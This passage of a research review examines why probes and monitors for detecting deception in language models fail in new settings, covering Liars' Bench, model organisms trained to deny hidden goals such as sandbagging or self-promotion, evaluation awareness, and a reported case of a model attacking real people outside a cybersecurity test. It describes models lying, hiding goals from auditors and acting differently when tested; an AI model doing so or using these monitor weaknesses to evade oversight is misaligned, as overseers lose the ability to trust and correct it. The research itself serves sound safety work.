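Suppose a monitor trained on such tests catches 80% of deceptive transcripts at a 1% false-positive rate, and keeps both rates in deployment. The operator then uses it for self-training on a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are deceptive. The monitor correctly labels 800 transcripts as deceptive but also mislabels 9,990 honest ones, so about 93% of its deceptive pseudo-labels are wrong. If the false alarms have something in common, such as honest discussion of fraud, the next monitor could learn to detect that instead of deception. Raising the threshold would reduce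 the false alarms, but more deceptive transcripts would be labeled honest in the training data.

Researchers could try self-training a monitor on test scenarios that gradually become more like deployment, since step-by-step self-training worked when every example changed a little at a time. They would still need labels to check whether it had worked. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their methods on labeled data from a domain that was in neither the training nor the final test data, and most of the methods still failed to beat ordinary training. If one in 1,000 deployment transcripts were deceptive, a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about three deceptive ones, too few to tell whether self-training had improved the monitor's recall.

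## Why do deception probes fail in new settings?

To test directly whether probes work in new settings, researchers need labeled lies from several settings. Kretschmar and colleagues released such a collection, Liars' Bench, in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as seven datasets with 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

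The benchmark's main detector, the Mean Probe, averages over the tokens of a reply and is trained on pairs in which the same statement follows an honest instruction in one case and a deceptive instruction in the other. A second probe uses the model's activations at the word "No", which is inserted as the model's answer to "Was your last response deceptive?" A third detector is a language model that judges the transcript. For comparison, an Upper-Bound Probe is trained on labels from the benchmark itself.

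Kretschmar and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The probes trained on instruction pairs then had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, or chance, on most of the datasets. Their AUROCs varied far more. The table gives the Mean Probe's results at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example whether it is human | 1.00 |
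| Instructed deception | Facts, when the prompt encourages lying | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Its use of inside information | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

On the other three models, the Mean Probe's average AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.57. The language model judge did best overall, but it couldn't detect the lies in the knowledge report, because nothing in the transcript reveals what the model knows.

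### Denying hazardous knowledge

In the knowledge report dataset, the model has to say only whether it knows the answer to a question on a subject such as biosecurity. A denial is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. The Mean Probe's AUROC was 0.12, which means it usually scored lies as less deceptive than honest responses. But the Upper-Bound Probe reached 0.97, so the two classes are almost separable within this dataset.

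The lies and honest answers are also almost separable by wording. In Llama's share of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Flagging every denial would catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. The Mean Probe must have scored most claims to know a hazardous answer as more deceptive than most denials.

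Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same inversion in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They added examples from DolusChat to the training data and tried five kinds of probe, some nonlinear, at two depths. Every AUROC on the knowledge report was between 0.12 and 0.19, while probes trained on half of that dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. They conclude that the model represents ordinary fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

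Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that chance could explain why a probe's scores invert on the knowledge report. They retrained the Mean Probe on Llama by the same recipe, and its AUROC on that dataset was 0.109 at layer 20 but 0.936 at layer 40. They also scored the layer-40 activations along 1,000 random directions, and the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.926. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so the range should also extend down to about 0.07. Many arbitrary directions evidently separate denials from claims of knowledge, and chance determines which of the two scores higher. An inversion on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that lies about knowledge form an opposite cluster, although the range for random directions may be narrower at layer 20, where the inversion occurred.

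The layer-40 probe would still have been useless as a monitor. At the benchmark's threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

### A better direction that training misses

Training can also find the wrong direction when a better one is available. After removing ambiguous replies, Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive and 59 honest role-playing replies left to train their probe. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so by Cover's theorem many directions can separate so few points, and the one that transfers can't be identified from the labels alone.

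The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports that could conceal insider trading, 0.606 on sandbagging, and 0.874 on a later stage of the trading scenario, in which the model had to confirm that it hadn't used inside information. Yoo and Skapars then trained new probes on labels from each test setting, using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most. These probes reached 0.936 on the reports, 0.869 on sandbagging and 0.950 on the confirmations. The 100 directions therefore contained the necessary information, but the probe trained on the role-playing labels hadn't learned to use it.

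Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find a better subset of directions. It starts with no directions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on labeled examples from the test setting, until the gain falls to 0.001 or less. The search selected an average of 15 directions for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On examples not used in the search, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Taking the same number of directions in order of variance matched the search only on the confirmations, where the original probe already worked.

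Because the search needs labels from the new setting, Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing directions without any data from it. For each of the 100 directions, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. No direction got more than 6 out of 10, and 19 got a 6 in each of two runs.

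A probe using those 19 directions reached 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. One of the 19 directions contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a difference that could plausibly recur in other settings. But GPT-5-mini gave a 3 to a direction that contrasted language about medical leave with language about project updates, and the greedy search had chosen that direction for both the reports and sandbagging.

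In these experiments, the probes failed because of their training set, so the failure doesn't show that the settings lack a shared signal. The evidence for a *single* shared direction is weaker. The final selections for the two insider-trading tests share no directions, even though both tests use the same scenario. But some of the 100 directions may be nearly interchangeable, so different selections could reflect the same signal. The study used only one model and one training set.

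### Labels that fit two concepts

More data won't help if the training labels describe two concepts equally well. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In the game with allies and rivals, there are four kinds of conversation:

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for | Score from a probe for the secret bit | Score from a probe for the called-for answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
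| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the probes give identical scores, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of data from allies, including held-out test data. With rivals, the first probe has an AUROC of 1 for the secret bit and the second has an AUROC of 0. More generally, if a probe's AUROC with rivals is *a* for the secret bit, its AUROC for the called-for answer is 1 − *a*, because the two labels are opposites.

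The labels also don't determine which concept a trained probe will follow. Jayabahu trained two models that gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was. Probes trained on these models' conversations with allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit in conversations with rivals, so neither was inverted. In another experiment, two probes for the same Llama-3.1-8B model were both perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probe that scored 0.080 was trained with the same system prompt wording as the test.

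Jayabahu's mixed probe, trained on both allies and rivals, recovered the bit perfectly, but the prompt contains the bit, so the probe might have detected a copy of it. Jayabahu wrote a harder version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities under a given rule. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. In the later layers, a probe trained on two of the four question templates reached 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two.

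In this game, too, the activations contained a signal that the training data obscured. But the signal is the secret bit, which is 1 in half of the honest conversations and half of the deceptive ones, so a monitor would have to compare it with the model's answer to detect a lie. Training the mixed probe also requires labeled examples with rivals, which an operator may not have before discovering the model's deception.

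Instruction pairs can cause the same problem. Their label records whether the prompt asked for deception, while an operator wants to know whether the model deceived anyone. Suppose a model lies at rate *d*ₕ under the honest instruction and *d*_d under the deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, the labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d]

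In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to 11.8% of rivals under one honest instruction and 68.8% under the matching deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on whether the model lied 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so its two sets of labels were identical. If the two sets disagree in only 1% of cases, collecting 25 disagreements takes about 2,500 examples.

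Uninstructed deception, which nobody asked the model for, may make better training data. Luikham found that probes trained on uninstructed deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on uninstructed deception. It was hard to predict from the uninstructed prompts whether the reply would be deceptive, since a probe at the prompt's last token had an AUROC of only 0.604. Luikham suggests that these probes may have relied less on features of one setting because the signal in uninstructed deception is subtler, or because its labels, which came from a language model, are noisier.

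### Likelihood, persona and compliance

Other concepts can also coincide with honesty in training data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets that each reverse one of these links:

- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually more probable than false ones. Here the prompt includes wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer next.
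- **Persona belief.** The system prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the tests. The team then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and this probe passed all three. That training data makes its success on the compliance test unsurprising, so the other two results are better evidence that a direction for truth exists and that earlier training sets had mixed it with something else.

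The target here is also truth rather than deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the prompt has told it to play a flat-earther. They chose this definition because the falsehood can harm a user whether or not the prompt asked for it. But a probe that passes their tests would flag some open role-play that deceives nobody.

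### When lies and honest answers share their words

In the knowledge report, 78 of Llama's lies and 112 of its honest answers consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test for the effect of wording by comparing only these replies, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a denial.

They mainly studied persona directions, the differences between a model's averages for deceptive and honest characters. They added four characters who deny knowledge they have, and six honest counterparts, to Mahadik and Skapars's characters. With all the characters included, the direction had an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama's whole knowledge report. But at the benchmark's threshold, a direction built from only the ten new characters flagged 88% of lies, 95% of honest denials and 0% of honest claims to know the answer, so it was detecting denials whether or not they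 were true.

On the identical replies, Llama's three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721. This is not evidence of a deception signal, because the central 95% of random directions had AUROCs of up to 0.733. Even a random direction can separate the lies from the honest denials fairly well, because the two groups answer different questions and the activations carry enough information about those questions to tell the groups apart.

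Al Zami and colleagues then built a *knowledge direction* without using any lies. Claude wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers inserted the same denials of knowledge as the model's replies to both sets, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's to get the direction. If the activations during a denial differ depending on whether the model can answer the question, the direction should separate false denials from honest ones.

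The table compares AUROCs on replies with the same wording. The last column gives the top of the central 95% of random directions.

| Model | Lies and honest denials | Best persona direction | Probe trained on instruction pairs | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 and 112 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 and 729 | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
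| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 and 128 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 and 85 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions on Llama and Mistral and narrowly beat them on Qwen. Gemma's sample is too small to tell whether it did so there, because an AUROC near 0.6 with 34 lies has a standard error of about 0.06. For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same in every reply. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs did about as well as the knowledge direction, so instruction pairs can contain useful information even though the Mean Probe inverted at layer 20.

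The direction may not measure knowledge. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction could partly reflect topic or phrasing. When the replies were not identical, the direction also depended on their wording. Its AUROC on Llama's whole knowledge report fell from 0.865 to 0.349 when Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of the direction that distinguishes denials from assertions. Removing that part made almost no difference on the identical replies.

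Even if the direction measures knowledge, that wouldn't show that these lies belong to the same cluster as other lies, because knowing an answer isn't deceptive and an honest "I know" should also score high. Across all of each model's ordinary datasets, the knowledge direction averaged 0.825 on Llama and 0.775 on Mistral, but only 0.546 on Qwen and 0.515 on Gemma. Other probes therefore fail on the knowledge report partly because of their training data, but it remains unproven that these lies share a signal with other lies.

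Elsewhere in Liars' Bench, the persona directions did better on Llama. The direction built from all the characters transferred with an average AUROC of 0.916 across Llama's datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Directions built from random characters rarely exceeded 0.828. On Qwen, the direction built from all the characters reached only 0.453, below the single-dataset probes' 0.559. Qwen seldom played its characters convincingly at first. A new prompt mostly fixed this, but the AUROC rose only to 0.469.

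### Deceptive context and deceptive content

Tests of deception can differ in what makes a reply deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) distinguishes deception defined by context from deception defined by content.

In the AI Liar test set, the same reply is honest after one prompt and deceptive after another. For example, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The reply is honest when the shirt in the prompt contains no cotton and deceptive when it is made of cotton. In the role-playing set, the prompt stays the same and the reply changes. A student who has missed a deadline through poor planning either admits it or invents a grandmother's emergency surgery.

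Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 306 true facts, formatted like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs. The probes used only the tokens of the shortened fact. Those tokens were the same after the honest and the deceptive prompt, so only the context distinguished honest from deceptive examples in the training data.

| Test | Range of AUROCs for the five probes |
|---|---|
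| New facts with the training prompts | 0.948–1.000 |
| AI Liar (defined by context) | 0.818–0.992 |
| Role-playing (defined by content) | 0.554–0.706 |

On the role-playing set, the best probe caught only 7.8% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

A probe that detected only whether the prompt had set up a deception could score perfectly on AI Liar but would perform at chance on the role-playing set, because the honest and deceptive replies there follow the same prompt. The best probe scored 0.706, between these extremes, so it probably responded to some of the content too. Similarly, von Klinski and colleagues found that earlier probes failed more often on role-played falsehoods when the true and false replies followed the same character prompt.

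AI Liar may also overstate how well deception by context transfers. It has only 27 scenarios. In the T-shirt example, only the deceptive prompt mentions a high reward for making the sale, so the probe could be detecting the incentive rather than the false assurance.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size may also explain the low role-playing scores, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on role-playing with Llama-3.3-70B and similar training pairs. If size is the reason, context and content may share a direction in larger models that is weak or absent in smaller ones. Yoo and Skapars's results suggest that Llama-3.1-8B also has some usable overlap between settings. Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs were unlikely to reveal a direction for deceptive content, because the two replies in each pair had the same text. A fairer test would train a probe on both kinds of example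 and evaluate it on new scenarios of each kind.

### Training on several settings at once

If narrow training data cause most of these failures, training a probe on several settings should improve its performance in a new one. Al Zami and colleagues tested this on Llama, using five Liars' Bench datasets and a set of instruction pairs. Probes trained on five of the six sets averaged an AUROC of 0.850 on the remaining set, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single set. Without the knowledge-report dataset, the averages were 0.915 and 0.758.

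This is better evidence of a shared direction than the success of joint training alone, because the test set was left out of training, but the sets aren't wholly independent. The instruction pairs and the instructed-deception dataset both involve factual lies encouraged by a prompt, so leaving one out still leaves similar data in training. The results also don't measure whether a density gap separates the honest and deceptive answers.

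Adding variety to the training data doesn't always help. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from DolusChat was not the best training set for any of the four Liars' Bench datasets they tried. But all three kinds came from DolusChat, so the mixture may have varied the type of lie without varying the setting much. The best layer to probe also depended on the test dataset. On the harm-pressure choice dataset, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through Mistral's layers and 0.31 two-thirds of the way through. An operator without labels from the new setting wouldn't know which layer to use.

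A much larger and more varied training set may overcome some of these problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes only on falsehoods that can be identified from the context. On politically motivated falsehoods, which contradict the model's beliefs, all four probes still had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model they tested except the smallest.

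## Do models trained to deceive show the same signal as models told to deceive?

The politically motivated falsehoods in *Telling FIBS* are unusual because they came from how developers trained the models. In most labeled examples of deception, a prompt tells the model to deceive or gives it a motive. The deception that safety researchers fear most would also arise in training, in a model that had learned a goal its developers didn't intend and was hiding it. The prompt wouldn't mention deceiving anyone, so a probe that had learned to detect instructions to lie could do well on prompted lies but miss this deception.

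Researchers have no collection of real cases to test, so they train models, called model organisms, to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues, who found that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, surveyed seven families of these organisms. They found little evidence that the models believed anything contrary to what they said. One earlier model, for example, was supposed to assume that every user was female while denying that it knew the user's gender, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases. Many of the organisms were also versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is poor at describing itself. When asked about four hidden behaviors that nobody had trained into it, Llama falsely claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a model knows this little about itself, its false denials may be mistakes rather than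 lies.

### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each organism has one of seven secrets. Two of the secrets are beliefs about the user's gender. The other five are habits: giving wrong answers to math questions in English, fabricating citations on AI safety, steering users away from harming animals, praising Anthropic researchers' work uncritically, and self-promotion. Training each secret into both models would have made 14 organisms, but the team dropped one because it didn't lie consistently.

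The training had four steps:

1. The team wrote a prompt that described the secret and told the model to acknowledge it in its reasoning but deny it in its answers.
2. Claude generated about 2,000 questions, and the model answered them, along with some ordinary trivia, under this prompt.
3. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the transcripts to make the behavior more consistent.
4. The team deleted the prompt and trained the model on the edited transcripts, so that it learned to act as if the prompt were still there.

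When a user asks the resulting model about their own gender, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. It then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

To check that the models held these beliefs, the team discarded transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. But the models had learned to write this reasoning, so it might not reflect what produced their answers. The team also tested the gender and math models on new tasks that involved the belief only indirectly. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip" uses *contente* for a female speaker and *content* for a male one. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Even a fully consistent model might not reach 100%, because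 it can complete many of the tasks without using the belief.

### What fine-tuning does to detection

The team then asked each model about its secret, along with control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. They retrained the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier for each model. The table gives median results, with prompted lies by the original Qwen models for comparison.

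| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell short, probably because its threshold was set on ordinary chat and was wrong for these conversations.

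The language model judge did much better than the other detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the judge reads the model's reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this selection favors the judge.

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, they also gave the gender prompts to the original Qwen 3.5 27B. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted denials, so its lower score on the trained gender models is probably due to fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both were near chance on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

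This control covers only one type of secret and one base model. It also changes where the model gets the user's supposed gender and the instruction to deny knowing it. The prompted model can read both in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model has to draw them from its weights. The Did-You-Lie probe may therefore rely on information in the prompt. If so, its failure wouldn't show that the model represents trained lies differently from other lies.

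### The same secrets, with better results

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the Qwen 3.6 versions of all seven secrets with probes trained on their own dataset, FIBS, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked each model about the goal it had and about goals it didn't have. The model denied both, so the first denial was a lie and the second was honest. They then deleted the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The score was the difference between the probe's output when the answer was "Yes" and when it was "No".

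The team also trained an eighth model, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. The table gives the results for their main probe, which combines information from six layers and many tokens. The "self-report" column shows how strongly the model leans toward answering "No" to the added question.

| Secret | Probe AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate | Self-report AUROC | Probe AUROC after the behavior appears in context |
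|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Fabricated citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Wrong math answers | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| User is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| User is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

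The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The same question can call for a lie from one model and an honest denial from another, so a probe that reacted only to topic would do well on some models and badly on others. Asking each model whether it had told the truth, and measuring how strongly it leaned toward "No", identified lies about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. A probe may add little to this method in these models.

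The probe failed most clearly on the math model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's wording may interfere with the probe, because its reasoning tends to include "I am trained to underperform" where other models state directly what they know or do. They also suspect that the model doesn't believe it has the goal of underperforming when a conversation contains no math. When they added an earlier turn in which the model answered a math question wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

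The improvement is weak evidence that the probe can detect a belief stored only in the weights. Seeing its own behavior may have made the model aware of the goal, but the wrong answer also puts evidence against the denial into the conversation, and the probe was trained on falsehoods that the context contradicts.

### One denial, two kinds of customer

The Bird Labs model is a cleaner test of whether the probe responds to what the model believes. A line in its system prompt says whether the user is an enterprise customer or a free one. The model learned to steer enterprise customers' questions about graphics processors toward Bird Labs and to deny doing so. With free customers, it learned to behave like the original Qwen. On new questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free customers. It denied having the goal in all 92 enterprise-customer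 interrogations and all 90 free-customer interrogations.

The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of those to free customers, where the AUROC was 0.745. The weights were identical and the prompts differed only in the customer's tier, so the probe seems to respond to something that the enterprise setting activates. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free customers may "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

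If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would get a denial that seemed honest and a low probe score. To find a hidden goal with a probe, an operator would first need to know which setting activates that goal.

The free-customer AUROC also gives reason to be cautious about the other results. If those denials are honest, it compares two sets of honest answers, and a detector that responded only to lying should score about 0.5. The extra 0.245 must then come from something else, perhaps the subject of the questions. The same thing may have raised the AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender models, which makes them weaker evidence that the detector responds to lying.

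### Why the two studies disagree

The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on the model's own answers about which country a city is in, and it uses activations from one layer at a single token. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on much more varied data, and it uses more of the activations. They measured how well each probe separated lies from honest answers to control questions. The median AUROC on the seven shared secrets was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for their own.

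They also trained simpler probes on FIBS, each using one layer at the last token. These reached medians between 0.74 and 0.86 in the four deeper layers. Probe design therefore explains about half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The team didn't separate the effects of the training data, the questions and the other differences between the studies.

For this comparison, the transcript included the model's reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, so a probe could detect a contradiction between the reasoning and the model's denial. With the reasoning deleted, the main probe's median on the seven shared secrets is 0.90. An average of linear probes from several layers reaches 0.89, so separating these lies doesn't seem to require a curved boundary.

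The choice of measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. On the seven shared secrets, the main FIBS probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, barely better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The FIBS probe also had an advantage, because its threshold was set using each model's own honest denials rather than ordinary chat. The comparison is rough, since a different threshold could raise the FIBS probe's balanced accuracy. But both studies are consistent with probes ranking trained lies above honest answers fairly well, yet missing most of those lies when false alarms have to be rare.

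For a typical model in this test, an operator who plotted the probe's scores without labels would probably see no dip between lies and honest denials. The observed medians are close to what two equal bell curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart would give, which is an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of about 40% at a 2% false-positive rate. Two such curves merge into a single hump. A density gap could still exist in another direction that the probe doesn't use.

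Politically motivated falsehoods separate much better, but Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. The excluded answers, 81% to 92% of each model's total, might fill any gap between the two groups.

Both studies used versions of Qwen trained on transcripts or outputs from a model following a prompt. Cooney and colleagues warn that the trained models' behavior may still resemble prompted behavior, and that models may internally represent lies that arise at other stages of training differently. Neither study trained its models to evade detectors, and such training can change the signals that detectors rely on.

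### Lies and reflexes

A detector can also appear to fail because the labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues draw on research on animals to distinguish misleading others by reflex or habit from trying to change what they believe. An opossum plays dead by reflex, and a dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice closer to the opossum or the dog, and they raise the same doubt about sleeper agents.

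They also discuss a harder case, a model that summarizes loan applications. It was rewarded in training for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities without representing why. To tell which, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior adapts.

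Such reflexes could hide a real cluster of lies. Suppose a detector catches every real lie, but half of the examples labeled as lies are sentences the model recites without believing they are false. If the detector scores these like honest answers, its AUROC will be 0.75, the same score both of Cooney and colleagues' probes got on trained lies.

The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues make this explanation unlikely for most of the seven secrets. By the same calculation, at an AUROC of 0.91, at most 18% of the labels could be wrong. But at the math model's AUROC of 0.63, up to 74% could be wrong, so most of its supposed lies might not be lies. These limits assume that the detector responds only to lying.

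Labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's part of the harm-pressure choice dataset in Liars' Bench. The checker disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checker could be mistaken too, but some of the poor results on this dataset may come from bad labels rather than a missing signal.

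### Evidence of belief

Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method can already expose, as Cooney and colleagues point out. These lies may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. If the labels come from a model's written reasoning, deception that the model doesn't mention there will be labeled honest, and a detector could miss all of it and still score well.

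Written reasoning can also be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A researcher would therefore attribute different beliefs to the model depending on whether they relied on its reasoning or its answers.

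Newer models also need to write down less. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

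Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem in another experiment. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a supposed answer key that sometimes pointed to a different option. A model that switches its answer may be lying, or it may now trust the key. The team therefore tested the reply "Yes" to the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the model switched, this reply is false whatever it now thinks the right answer is. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the main probe's AUROC was near the maximum. The method still depends on the model knowing how it would have answered, and the pressure comes from the prompt rather than from training.

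### Models that suspect a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may not be trying to deceive anyone, even if what it says is false. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to have written various prompts. It very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers for scenarios from a standard honesty test, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. The question may have made the artificiality more noticeable, so this doesn't prove that the model suspected a test while acting out the scenarios.

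Current models raise the possibility that they are being tested without anyone prompting them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, researchers would have few transcripts for checking whether deception looks the same when the model suspects nothing.

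A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measure closer to behavior. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

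If the deceptive examples come from contrived scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary chat, a probe could separate them by detecting the model's suspicion that it is being tested, rather than deception. The hidden-goal experiments are less prone to this problem because both the lies and the honest denials answer direct questions about secret behavior. Cooney and colleagues describe another problem that these experiments can't rule out, in which a capable model makes its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and saves subtler ones for deployment.

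## How much data and computing does a working monitor need?

An operator who builds a monitor has to pay for labeled examples, computing on every response, and people to review what the monitor flags. Labeling happens mostly before deployment, while the other two costs grow with traffic. Spending less on labeling or computing can raise the cost of review if the resulting monitor produces more false alarms.

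### Labels that come from the transcript

Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which end in a knowing falsehood. The transcripts come from 28 families that differ in topic or format, including chats, tool use, long documents, games of Werewolf and negotiations over a used laptop.

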